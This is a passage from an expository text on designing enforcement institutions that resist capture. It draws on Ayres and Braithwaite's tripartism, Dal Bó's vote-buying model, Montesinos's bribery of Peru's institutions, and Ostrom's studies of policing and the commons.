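The strength of the effect also depends on the country. In an abstract on Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum argues that party and electoral systems can unite powers that a constitution separates, or the reverse. A prime minister who needs the support of four parties to stay in office may face more resistance than a president whose party controls the legislature.

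A designer can also use party rivalry as a check on the government. If a minority in the legislature can open an inquiry and demand documents without the majority's consent, people with a motive to investigate also have the means. But the opposition gains from embarrassing the government whether or not the accusation is true, so another body should judge what the inquiry finds.

Outside politics, any loyalty shared across institutions can have the same effect as a political party. The marketplace's authority and tribunal might have separate budgets, buildings and legal powers, but if the staff of both came from the same five firms and hoped to return to them, they would have little reason to expose each other.

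### Adding a public-interest group

People outside the government may have a stronger motive to see a rule enforced. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed involving them through "tripartism". A public-interest group, such as an environmental organisation or a trade union, receives all the information the regulator has. It joins the regulator's negotiations with the firm and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

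In a unionised factory, workers would elect a safety representative who could accompany the inspector, attend the meeting after the inspection and receive the report. If the inspector ignored a dangerous machine, the representative could take the enforcement action instead. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines.

In ordinary regulation, firms and inspectors cooperate best when they meet repeatedly and know each other well. But repeated contact also makes bribery easier, because each side can gradually learn whether the other is corruptible and will keep a bargain. Agencies often respond by rotating inspectors or giving them less discretion, which makes useful cooperation harder too.

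Ayres and Braithwaite began with John Scholz's pollution game. Each year, a firm either complies with the purpose of the rules or evades them, and the agency enforces the rules either flexibly or to the letter.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

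The firm saves $1 million by evading whether the agency is strict or flexible, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict whether the firm evades or complies. If they play only once, the firm evades and the agency is strict, although both would prefer compliance and flexibility. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

Repeated dealings between the agency and the firm can solve this problem. The agency can play tit-for-tat, staying flexible until the firm evades and then being strict until the firm complies again. Evasion saves the firm $1 million in the first year but costs it an extra $1 million in every later year it keeps evading. In this example, evasion stops being worthwhile if the firm values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today.

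Capture undermines the threat of punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture by *α*, the weight the agency gives to the firm's interests, which leaves 1 − *α* for the agency's original aims. Suppose, for illustration, that removing a ton of pollution is worth $40,000 to the public. Punishing an evasive firm removes 25 more tons, worth $1 million, and costs the firm $2 million. In millions of dollars, the firm's weighted loss is 2*α* and the weighted public benefit is 1 − *α*. The agency lets the firm pollute unpunished if the loss is greater than the benefit, which happens when *α* is above one-third.

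A little sympathy for the firm can also be useful. A strict agency that punishes a cooperative firm gains 25 tons, worth $1 million, but imposes another $2 million in costs. An agency that considers the firm's losses may leave it alone, and Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture when it turns mutual hostility into cooperation. But with the numbers above, the agency stops harassing honest firms at the same level of *α* at which it stops punishing dishonest ones, so the firm would choose to be dishonest because that is cheaper. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted a professional culture that disapproves of both harassing cooperative firms and ignoring cheats.

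Giving groups the right to sue raises the cost of capture, because any one group can start enforcement and the firm must therefore win over the agency and every group. If each costs *L* to capture and there are *N* groups, the total is (*N* + 1)*L*. Suppose capturing the agency costs $300,000 a year, while evasion without punishment saves the firm $1 million. With no groups, the firm profits by $700,000 from capture. With one group, the profit falls to $400,000, and with three, the firm loses $200,000. The simplest version of tripartism has only one group, which in this example would not be enough to make capture unprofitable.

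The calculation also assumes that capturing a group costs as much as capturing the agency. A small charity might accept much less money to stay silent, and dividing power can make each official cheaper to bribe. But Ayres and Braithwaite point out that some activists cannot be bought. If even one group has such a leader, the firm wastes the money it spent on the others.

### Who watches the group?

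Ayres and Braithwaite admit that public-interest groups can be corrupt too. Another layer of guards would only raise Juvenal's question of who guards the guards, so Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition. If a group's leaders become corrupt, rivals inside it can replace them, other groups can compete for its seat, and angry members can leave and form a new group. They call this contestable guardianship. They borrowed the idea from economists who argue that even a monopolist may keep its prices low if high prices would attract competitors.

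Competition works only if members can find out what their leaders have done. Ayres and Braithwaite would give all members access to the regulator's information, which would reveal that the regulator had ignored a violation. That information might not reveal that the group had taken money to stay silent, and members may take its silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Madison's questions about appointment and pay also apply here. In the simplest version, the state or a council of groups selects the group that takes part. Ayres and Braithwaite also want the state to fund weak groups so that they can hire experts. A captured agency that influenced either decision could pick a friendly group or cut the budget of an aggressive one. Another part of government should therefore handle both the selection and the funding.

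A loyal group may cause the opposite problem by punishing firms that have done nothing wrong. Its leaders may win more support by fighting a company than by quietly reaching a good settlement with it. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 US states and found that labour involvement made enforcement less effective. Ayres and Braithwaite question how much this shows, because Scholz measured involvement by complaints per worker, and ineffective enforcement may cause complaints.

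They expect better information to make groups more reasonable. In the pollution game, a group that cannot tell whether the firm is complying always gains 25 tons by demanding strict enforcement. If it can see the firm's records, it can punish only evasion and benefit from long-term cooperation. A group that sues anyway has to convince a judge, probably against the evidence of both the firm and the agency.

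A group that demands more than the law requires may still bring the outcome closer to what the law requires. Suppose the law requires a firm to remove 100 tons, the firm offers 60, and the agency settles with the firm halfway, at 80. If a group with as much bargaining power as the firm demands 120, a settlement halfway between the firm's offer and the group's demand would be 90. The group would move the settlement further from the legal requirement only if it demanded more than 180 tons.

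Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. They cited research by Carson and Henenberg suggesting that most worker representatives do not take enforcement action against their employer. Those representatives have the legal means to do so, but they work for the firm they would have to prosecute. Ayres and Braithwaite thought groups would probably need salaried lawyers to make the right to sue effective.

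In the marketplace, a buyers' association could do this job. If each of the 200,000 buyers paid 50 cents a month, it would have $1.2 million a year for analysts and lawyers. Each buyer would still be tempted to let the others pay, so the marketplace might have to collect the fee automatically. The association would need access to the trading logs and the right to bring a case to the tribunal without the authority's permission.

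### A checklist for diverging interests

A designer can ask four questions to judge whether an enforcement body has a real reason to oppose the regulated party or another enforcer that has stopped doing its job.

- Who appoints its members, and who can remove or reappoint them? The regulated party should have no influence over these decisions. If one person or party appoints the members of every body, separate offices and legal powers may make little difference.
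- Who pays for it? A budget fixed for several years is safer than one that a rival or a regulated firm can cut after an unwelcome decision. In the Indian state of Gujarat, an experiment that changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors, among other things, made their reports more accurate.
- Where do its staff go next? A single long term without reappointment frees officials from pleasing whoever appointed them, but it makes their next employer more important. Limits on joining a regulated firm reduce this temptation, though they may also discourage people with useful experience from taking the job.
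- What does it gain by exposing another body? Ayres and Braithwaite note that regulators often avoid conflict simply because it is unpleasant, so even an honest official may need some reward for starting one. A large reward for every accusation would encourage false ones, so credit should depend on another body's confirming the violation. If tribunal members gain nothing by overturning a suspension and have to work with the authority's director the next morning, they will probably find a reason to uphold it.

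## Setting how many bodies must agree, and what it costs to buy them

Once several bodies have separate budgets, appointments and career paths, the designer has to choose a decision rule, the number of bodies that must agree before they can punish a firm. The rule can let any one body act alone, or it can require a majority or all of them to agree.

Requiring agreement guards against over-enforcement. If all five bodies in a marketplace must approve a suspension, an innocent firm is safe as long as one of them sees that the charge is false. But the same rule protects a guilty firm if just one body stays silent. If any body can act alone, a guilty firm has to silence all five, but one body's mistake can get an innocent firm suspended.

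### The arithmetic for five bodies

Suppose each of the five bodies has a 20 percent chance of being captured, independently of the others. An honest body always votes to punish a real violation, and a captured body never does.

If any one body can act alone, enforcement fails only when all five are captured, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If all five must agree, enforcement works only when none is captured, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so it fails about 67 percent of the time.

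If three must agree, enforcement fails when three or more are captured. Exactly three of the five bodies can be captured in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.2³ × 0.8², or 0.512 percent, for a total of 5.12 percent. Adding the chances that four are captured (0.64 percent) and that all five are (0.03 percent) gives 5.8 percent.

False alarms, by contrast, become rarer as more bodies must agree. If each of the five bodies has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an innocent firm, again independently, the chance that at least one does so is 22.6 percent. The chance that at least three do is 0.12 percent, and the chance that all five do is about one in three million.

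The best rule depends on how common real violations are and how much each kind of error costs. Suppose the bodies consider 100 cases a year, of which ten are real violations. Each unpunished violation costs buyers $1 million, and each wrongful suspension costs a firm $200,000.

| Bodies that must agree | Real violations unpunished | Innocent firms punished | Yearly cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
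| 1 | 0.03% | 22.6% | $4.1 million |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.3% | $0.5 million |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.12% | $0.6 million |
| 4 | 26% | 0.003% | $2.6 million |
| 5 | 67% | almost 0% | $6.7 million |

In this example, requiring two bodies to agree is best. If a wrongful suspension cost $1 million instead, requiring three would be best.

These percentages hold only if the bodies fail independently. If a common cause, such as a shared data supplier, can disable all five at once, the true chance of failure under the first rule is much higher than 0.03 percent.

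### Why vetoes can help a captor

Constitutional vetoes do not always protect against capture, and sometimes they help it. A regulated party that captures an enforcer usually wants it to do nothing, and vetoes make it easier for a government to do nothing. In the United States, a bill normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, so any of the three can stop an oppressive law. But a company that wants a new safety law to fail also needs only one of them on its side.

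Dividing enforcement by function can create the same weakness. Suppose one office monitors the marketplace, a second brings charges and a third judges them. A firm goes unpunished if any of the three is captured. If each has a 20 percent chance of capture, all three are honest only 51 percent of the time, so 49 percent of violations go unpunished. If a single office with the same chance of capture did all three jobs, only 20 percent of violations would go unpunished.

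One remedy is to let several bodies start a case, including public-interest groups like those Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but the tribunal would still be a single point of failure.

Some captors also want over-enforcement, as in the Amazon bribery case. If *k* out of *n* bodies must agree on a sanction, a firm must capture *k* of them to get a rival punished and *n* − *k* + 1 of them to avoid punishment itself. With five bodies, these two numbers always add up to six, so raising *k* makes it harder to get a rival punished but easier to avoid punishment.

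A designer can partly avoid this trade-off by using different rules for different steps. Any one of the five bodies could open an investigation and publish what it found, while a suspension would need three votes. A guilty firm could still escape punishment by capturing three bodies, but it would have to capture all five to keep the violation secret.

### Buying a committee for $30

So far, capture has been a matter of chance. A real briber chooses whom to approach and what to offer.

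The simplest assumption is that each body has a fixed price, say $5 million. Suppose the five price-fixing firms can spend up to the $24 million a year they gain from their scheme. If any one body can punish them, the firms must buy all five bodies for $25 million, which is more than the scheme is worth. If three bodies must agree, the firms need to buy three for $15 million. If all five must agree, they need to buy only one for $5 million.

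But prices may not be fixed. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) showed that an outsider who can pay extra for a decisive vote may be able to control a committee at almost no cost.

Suppose a three-member tribunal votes on whether to drop the case against the five firms, and two votes are enough to drop it. Each member wants the case to continue, perhaps because they care about the buyers, and would suffer a loss equivalent to $100,000 if the tribunal dropped it. A single judge who felt the same way would not drop the case for less than $100,000.

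The firms offer each member $10 for voting to drop the case, plus $100,000 if that vote is decisive. A vote to drop the case is decisive when exactly one of the other two members also votes to drop it. The table shows how a member fares in each situation.

| How the other two vote | Member votes to continue | Member votes to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Both to continue | $0 | $10 |
| One each way | $0 | $10 (a $100,000 loss, repaid, plus $10) |
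| Both to drop | −$100,000 | −$99,990 |

Voting to drop the case leaves the member $10 better off in every row. All three members can work this out, so they all vote to drop it. The vote is then 3–0, so no single vote was decisive and nobody earns the $100,000. The firms pay $30 in total, and the members suffer losses worth $300,000.

The offer works because each member controls only a small part of the decision. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó sums up a member's reasoning as "if I don't do it then someone else will". A single judge cannot reason this way, so bribing a committee can cost less than bribing one person.

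Promising one another to resist would not protect the members, because each would still gain $10 by breaking the promise, whatever the others did. Threatening to dismiss the whole tribunal if it drops a good case would not help either. The threat might raise each member's loss from $100,000 to $500,000, but the firms could raise the bonus for a decisive vote by the same amount and still never pay it.

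The result holds for committees of any size, as long as the briber does not need every vote. On a five-member committee, the firms need three votes but can make the offer to four or all five members, so that no single vote is decisive. Dal Bó points out that a bribed committee can therefore produce anything from a narrow majority to a unanimous decision, so the vote count alone does not reveal the bribery.

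A briber who needs every vote must pay for each in full, because each is decisive. When any one of five bodies can punish a firm alone, the firm needs all five to stay silent. If each body would lose *θ* from an unpunished violation, their silence costs at least 5*θ*. Under every other decision rule, the firm can approach one more body than it needs, and the price may fall almost to zero.

### What defeats these offers

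**Secret votes.** The $30 price depends on the firms knowing whose vote was decisive. If votes are secret and the firms see only the result, they can pay only for that, and they have to compensate two of the three members fully. This raises the price to slightly more than $200,000. The price is just as high if votes are public but the firms can make only simple offers, such as a fixed sum for each favourable vote.

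**Promises that nobody believes.** If the vote were 2–1, both members who had voted to drop the case would have cast decisive votes, and the firms would owe them $200,020. No court would enforce this debt, so the members have to trust the firms to pay it. Dal Bó examined what happens when members know all the offers and disbelieve them if they total more than the briber stands to gain. In the example, the firms would then have to gain more than $200,000 from the decision. This would stop a small firm, but not five firms with $24 million a year at stake. A rich briber may pay less than a poor one because its large promises are easier to believe.

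**A personal cost for each vote.** Members may also care about how they themselves vote. Voting to drop the case might trouble a member's conscience or prevent their reappointment, even if the case would have been dropped anyway. If this personal cost is $50,000 per member, the firms must pay that amount to all three, because each member bears it whether or not their vote is decisive. The price then rises to $150,000.

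This complicates the argument for secrecy, because outsiders cannot blame a member for a secret vote. In Dal Bó's comparison, the public replaces the whole committee after a bad decision if it does not know who voted for that decision. With the numbers above, secret votes would then cost the firms $300,000, twice as much as public ones. Once the personal loss from a bad vote is more than twice the loss from the decision itself, public votes are just as expensive to buy. They also let the public remove only the corrupt members.

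Dal Bó uses this to explain why citizens vote secretly in elections while legislators usually vote in public. Legislators, unlike citizens, must answer for their votes to the people they represent. Public voting helps only if those people can tell a good vote from a bad one. If the buyers in the marketplace mistook a vote to drop the case for a sensible compromise, publicity would not protect the tribunal.

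Separate enforcement bodies may have an advantage over a committee here. If each publishes its decision under its own name, its staff have a reputation to lose even when the other bodies would have let the firm off.

**Binding agreements among members.** The three members could agree that anyone who votes to drop the case must pay the others a large penalty. Most committees have no way to enforce this, but Dal Bó suggests that a disciplined political party might. Party loyalty can weaken the checks between branches of government, but it may also make legislators harder for an outsider to buy one by one, though the outsider might approach the party's leaders instead.

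**A right to change the rule.** Suppose that, after hearing the firms' offers, any member can demand that dropping the case require all three votes. Buying the decision then costs $300,000, because every vote is decisive. If the change needs all three members' consent, the firms can block it by fully compensating one member, for about $100,000. The vote on the change has to be secret, or the firms could manipulate it the same way as the original vote. Letting one member keep a case alive also makes it harder for the tribunal to drop cases against innocent firms.

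It is hard to tell how often bribers use such offers. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses a related tactic from the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa's attempts to bribe jurors. According to testimony, he tried to convince them that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believed this would think their own vote mattered less and might accept a smaller bribe.

Dal Bó also cites research suggesting that some American interest groups receive political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend on influence. His model could explain such cheap favours, but they do not prove it, since politicians may have wanted to grant some of them anyway. The model also has only one briber. A buyers' association with its own money could make competing offers and drive up the price, although buyers may never form one because their losses are small and scattered, as in Stigler's argument.

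### Why checks can make an official cheaper

Checks and balances may lower the price of a bribe, even when the briber has to pay it in full. Persson, Roland and Tabellini argued that well-designed checks reduce what officials can take for themselves. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013), Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik accept this but argue that an official who takes less is "cheaper to buy".

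For example, suppose a president can collect $100 million in taxes from the rich. He can give it all to the poor majority who elected him or keep some for himself. He cares about the poor, but he also wants money, and the first few million matter to him most. He values having $20 million as much as giving $40 million to the poor. Once he has $20 million, he would rather give an extra dollar to the poor than keep it.

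With no checks, he keeps $20 million and gives the poor $80 million. The rich cannot profitably bribe him to give less, because they would have to pay him more than a dollar for every dollar he withheld.

Now suppose a legislature prevents the president from keeping anything, so the poor should receive the full $100 million. Because he has taken nothing, he values a $20 million bribe as much as $40 million of help for the poor, so the bribe is just enough to persuade him to cut their share to $60 million. The rich pay $20 million and save $40 million. The poor end up with less than they got from the president who stole from them.

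The rich may not always be organised enough to offer a bribe. If *q* is the probability that they are, the poor can expect $(100 − 40*q*) million with checks and $80 million without them. The poor do better without checks when *q* is above 50 percent.

Several conditions have to hold for this argument to work.

- An organised group must be able to influence officials outside elections. If the rich can never bribe the president, voters in the model always keep the checks.
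- The courts must be weak. If honest judges prevent a share *s* of the bribes, the chance of successful bribery falls to (1 − *s*)*q*. When *q* is 80 percent and the judges stop half of the bribes, the chance is only 40 percent, and the poor in the example should keep the checks.
- The president must care about both money and the people who elected him. A president who cared only about money would keep all $100 million if nobody stopped him.

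Acemoglu and colleagues also find that voters are more likely to remove checks when there is more to redistribute. Higher potential tax revenue has this effect if officials care more about money than the president in the example does. This may matter in countries with valuable natural resources. In another version of the model, greater inequality has the same effect. The rich can lose by becoming better at bribery, because once *q* passes the threshold, voters remove the checks and the rich pay the full tax.

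### Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia

Voters in all three countries that Acemoglu and colleagues examine chose to give their presidents more power. In December 1999, 72 percent of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that replaced a two-house legislature with a single house and gave more power to President Hugo Chávez. In September 2008, 64 percent of Ecuador's voters approved one that let President Rafael Correa dissolve the legislature once in each term. In January 2009, 61 percent of Bolivia's voters approved one that strengthened President Evo Morales, although his party lacked the two-thirds majority in the constitutional assembly that it needed to get everything it wanted.

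In each country, earlier presidents had promised change and failed to deliver it. Ecuador's Abdalá Bucaram, for example, won the 1996 election promising redistribution, then cut public spending and lost office within a year. The new presidents blamed a wealthy elite that controlled the old parties and institutions. Correa told Ecuador's congress in 2007 that his government was not for sale, and mocked opponents who were looking for the official with the bag of money.

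This partly fits the theory. Voters seem to have believed that the rich could buy politicians, and they accepted stronger presidents as a remedy. In surveys that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, the share of Bolivians satisfied with democracy rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2009.

But they acknowledge that their evidence does not identify the mechanism, and that the presidents never explicitly argued that checks made them cheaper to bribe. A president who wants more power also has an obvious reason to call opponents corrupt. A simpler possible explanation is that voters wanted to weaken legislatures they thought the rich already controlled. In Venezuela, political scientists also point to economic decline and to rising oil revenue that paid for Chávez's programmes.

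The model also covers only one presidency. In all three countries, the changes let presidents run again, so voters who gave up checks to protect redistribution could not be sure the president would keep redistributing once he was harder to remove.

An inspector who loses opportunities to profit from the job may be more tempted by a bribe of a given size, and a good salary could reduce the temptation. On a committee, however, each member's salary has to depend on that member's own conduct. If members lose their salaries only when the whole committee makes a bad decision, firms can get round the penalty with Dal Bó's conditional bribes.

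### The price list in Peru

The evidence from these three countries consists largely of speeches and votes, but Peru has records of the bribes themselves. During the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos ran the secret police for President Alberto Fujimori and bribed many of the people who could have checked the president's power. He made them sign contracts and receipts, and he videotaped many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori re-elected.

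Most of the politicians received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and most senior judges probably received between $5,000 and $10,000. Channel 4, the most-watched television station, received $1.5 million a month. According to McMillan and Zoido, the typical payment to a television owner was about 100 times the payment to a judge or politician.

| Whom Montesinos bribed | How many he needed | Total monthly cost |
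|---|---|---|
| Opposition members of Congress | 10 of 69 for a bare majority | Less than $300,000 |
| Judges | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court | About $250,000 (a rough guess) |
| Television channels | Every widely watched one | More than $3 million |

McMillan and Zoido explain the difference partly by the number of people Montesinos needed. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five others to stay in theirs as informants. Because he had two more votes than he needed, no single member could demand a high price by threatening to leave. The same reasoning applied to the judges.

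Television worked like a rule that lets any one body act alone. If Montesinos bought every major channel except one, the last could still tell the whole country what he was doing, so each owner could demand a large share of what silence was worth to Montesinos.

McMillan and Zoido's other explanation is that more was at stake with television. Citizens can force out a corrupt government if enough of them act together, and each is more likely to act if they expect others to join in. When a scandal appears on national television, everyone learns about it and knows that others have too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that controlling the judges would have been worth little to Montesinos if he had not also controlled television.

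The checks also depended on one another. Honest judges could not easily expose corrupt ones, because the television channels that might have reported the corruption belonged to people Montesinos paid. Corrupt judges, in turn, helped him control television. In 1997, Channel 2 reported that Montesinos's income was far higher than his government salary. The government then stripped the channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship, so he could not legally own a channel. A compliant judge gave control of Channel 2 to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. The takeover provoked demonstrations in Lima and condemnation abroad, so the government could not easily do the same to every owner.

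Montesinos bought more legislators than he needed and paid them every month, whether or not their votes were decisive. In Dal Bó's example, by contrast, the briber gets the votes for almost nothing. One likely reason Montesinos had to pay more is that legislators who openly changed parties risked their own reputations, whatever the others did.

Montesinos also had to make illegal promises credible. The contract with Channel 2 looked like a legal document and included a penalty for late payment, but no court would have enforced it. Monthly instalments gave both sides a reason to continue. The videotapes let him threaten anyone who might turn against him, including Fujimori.

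### How the scheme came out

The tapes that protected Montesinos also exposed him. An opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, obtained one that showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Olivera played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000. Nobody has established how the tape left Montesinos's office.

Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. But he had not bribed Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, and it showed the tape repeatedly. The other channels then began showing it despite his threats, perhaps because too many people already knew. Kouri claimed on television that the money was a personal loan, which may have spread the story further. The government soon collapsed. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and Venezuelan authorities arrested Montesinos and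 returned him to Peru. More than 1,400 people later faced criminal charges over their part in his network.

Montesinos may have left Channel N alone because its audience was so small. He had dismissed *El Comercio*, the newspaper that owned the channel, because it printed only 80,000 copies. He may also have been unable to buy the channel, since the family that controlled the newspaper was financially secure and had a century-old reputation. Although it depended on someone stealing the tape, a small station that could publish without anyone's permission did what a minority of honest judges and legislators had been unable to do.

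### What the prices measure

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the prices that television was the strongest check on Peru's government. The prices are evidence of what Montesinos was willing to pay and what the sellers could demand, but they are less reliable as a ranking of how well each institution protects the public.

The price of a bribe depends on how many people the briber needs and on what each can do. A Supreme Court judge might have been able to do Montesinos great harm, but Montesinos could bribe three of the five judges and ignore the other two. If any single judge had been able to order his arrest, each judge's price would probably have been much higher. The price also depends on the recipient's wealth. A few thousand dollars a month was a large sum for a judge but not for the owner of a television channel. However, the channels had heavy debts, which may have made their owners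 easier to bribe.

Cash was also only part of what Montesinos used. He arranged favourable court rulings, jobs and government advertising, and he blackmailed some people with secretly filmed sexual encounters. The figures for judges are especially uncertain, because some records do not show how many payments a total covers. An earlier version of McMillan and Zoido's paper puts the bribes to Supreme Court judges at around $25,000 a month, and the later version puts most of them at $10,000 or less. Television is by far the most expensive in both versions, but the ratio of 100 to one is only approximate.

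The records also omit offers that people refused. Ivcher later told an American reporter that, six months before he lost his citizenship, he had turned down $19 million for control over his channel's news.

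## Many enforcers at once in commons and city policing

Montesinos could keep a price list for bribes because he knew whose votes or silence he needed. Someone who steals water from an irrigation canal shared by hundreds of farmers may not know whom to bribe. Bribing the guard achieves little if the next farmer in line can still complain. Polycentric governance relies partly on this kind of overlapping enforcement, although the idea began as an argument about American cities.

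### The dispute over metropolitan government

In the mid-twentieth century, many scholars thought that American metropolitan areas had too many governments. One urban area might contain dozens of cities, counties and special districts. Critics called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge the small units into larger ones, ideally under one dominant centre. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called that ideal "Gargantua" and questioned whether it was better.

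They proposed treating a metropolitan area as polycentric instead. Its formally independent governments can compete, sign contracts, work together, or take their disputes to a central body such as a court. If they do so consistently and predictably, they form a system. Only evidence from a particular area can show whether its governments do.

In a polycentric system, each centre holds its authority in its own right, and no one centre can give orders to the others as it could in a hierarchy. Ordinary decentralisation is different, because a ministry that lends powers to ten regional offices can take them back.

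An area with many independent governments is polycentric only if those governments can also adjust to each other. Suppose a town pollutes a river it shares with a town downstream. The two towns can adjust to each other if the downstream town can sue, help pay for a treatment plant or agree on joint inspections. If it can only put up with the dirty water, authority is merely fragmented. Vincent Ostrom returned to the subject a decade later in *Polycentricity* and kept formal independence as part of the definition.

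### Large and small police departments

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom studied the police to test the case for merging local governments. Reformers expected large departments to give better service for the money because they could spread their costs over more people and employ specialists.

She and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods, some with a small police department of their own and others under a big-city force. In the Indianapolis area, they compared small independent communities with nearby parts of the city. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, whether they had called the police, how quickly officers had come and how good the service was. They also worked in Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Across several indicators, they found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller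 ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

In a larger survey of 80 metropolitan areas, residents rarely received the same service from more than one department, so the feared duplication was uncommon. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments also produced more for a given budget than the most efficient ones in areas with few.

Size did help with some tasks. Areas were more efficient when many departments handled direct services such as patrols but only a few ran radio communications and crime laboratories. A hypothetical laboratory that costs $2 million a year would cost $40,000 per case if one town sent it 50 cases, but $2,000 per case if twenty towns sent it 1,000 in total. Merging patrols offers no such saving, because officers still have to drive down each street.

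The studies are good evidence that having many police forces is not necessarily wasteful. They are much weaker evidence about capture, because they measured service to residents and did not test whether small forces were harder to bribe. The lack of duplication also limits what they can show about capture. If only one force patrols a street and its chief takes money from an illegal casino, a second force in the next town does not help unless it has authority over the casino or the chief.

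### What long-lived commons have in common

Shared forests, pastures and canals offer better evidence on overlapping enforcement because many people watch the same resource. Economists call these common-pool resources. It is hard to keep people out of them, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others, so users are tempted to take too much, like the mayor and council who drew on one account.

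Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, examined communities that had managed such resources for between 100 and more than 1,000 years. She first tried to find particular rules that successful communities shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She then looked for more general regularities and called them design principles, although she did not think the users had planned their institutions around them. In a later revised wording, they amount to the following:

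1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
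7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, the users organise in several layers.

Monitoring, penalties, disputes and layers matter most for dividing enforcement.

### Who watches, and who pays the watchers

Around the Spanish city of Valencia, farmers take water from a canal in a fixed order. On his turn, each farmer may take as much as he needs, provided he wastes none. If his gate is closed when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line therefore stays near the canal, where he can easily see what the farmer ahead is doing.

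Everybody gains when someone punishes a cheat, but nobody wants to be the one who does it. The farmers partly solve this problem by watching each other while they wait for water. Watching takes a waiting farmer almost no effort, and if he stops a theft he gets his water sooner. The farmers also pay guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canals. The ditch-riders work for an elected chief, the syndic, who must own and farm land on the same canal. The farmers watch the ditch-riders in turn, and the syndic can lose his job if he distributes the water unfairly.

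Someone who wants to steal water may therefore have to buy the silence of the ditch-rider and every farmer close enough to see. One person who refuses can expose the thief, just as one television channel could expose Montesinos. Farmers who lose water will also want compensation for it, which makes their silence more expensive.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 limits each family to sending only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it can feed through the winter. An official keeps half of the fines from anyone who sends too many. Cheating is hard to hide because the villagers count the cows as soon as the animals reach the mountain, to work out each family's share of the cheese.

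Japanese villages paid some of their guards less formally. Young men patrolled the closed forests and meadows on horseback in pairs, and custom allowed them to demand cash and sake from anyone they caught. These payments resemble bribes, but they did not spare the offender the village's own penalties. The village took the offender's harvest, equipment and horse, and charged a separate fine to return the equipment and horse. A guard who accepted sake and let an offender keep the timber would have broken the custom.

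The Spanish town of Castellón, whose irrigation system resembled Valencia's, gave two-thirds of each fine to the syndic and a third to the accuser. This gave both a reason to over-enforce, yet fines were usually no more than a few pennies, far below what the rules allowed. If Castellón's syndics, like Valencia's, were farmers who depended on their neighbours' votes, they had little to gain by becoming hated. A distant agency with the same share of the fines might show less restraint.

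### What the fine books show

Castellón's surviving records of fines cover two years, with 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, or more than one a day. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42 percent of the fines were for taking water illegally or trying to, and most of the others were for damage such as flooding a road.

Ostrom used the books to estimate how often farmers stole water. Around 1,000 farmers each had about 25 opportunities to steal a year, or about 25,000 in total. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8 percent of those opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they recorded, farmers would have chosen not to steal about 97 percent of the time.

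The true rate could be higher, because a guard who took a bribe would not have recorded the theft. But guards whom thieves had thoroughly captured would probably not have produced more than one fine a day, and they could not have stopped farmers from bringing roughly 150 cases a year themselves. Records from two independent groups of accusers are more convincing than the same number from guards alone.

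### Fines that start small

Castellón's fines were far too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. In a drought, stolen water could save an entire crop. If the crop were worth $500 and the fine were $2, stealing would pay even if the guards caught every thief.

The fine was only part of the penalty, because the farmer's neighbours also learned what he had done. Ostrom argues that monitoring and commitment support each other. Many people will obey a rule as long as most others do, and regular fines show them that somebody is checking. About a third of Castellón's irrigators probably dealt with a guard over a violation in any given year. A harsh penalty might have made a usually honest farmer in a desperate situation resent the system and stop cooperating.

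Penalties can rise when a warning fails. The Japanese villages set fines according to the seriousness of the offence, the offender's past behaviour and their willingness to make amends. The most serious cases could end in complete ostracism or banishment. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes how lobster fishermen in Maine tie a rope round a trap that someone has put in the wrong place. The owner then knows that others have noticed. If the trap is in the wrong place again, the fishermen are likely to destroy it.

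Small fines also allow for the chance that the rule is wrong. A guard in the Japanese village of Hirano once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on a closed mountain. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. The village still fined them, but it had them donate to the school instead of the usual sake. It could not have banished thirty people, and if it had ignored them, everyone else would have concluded that important families could do as they liked.

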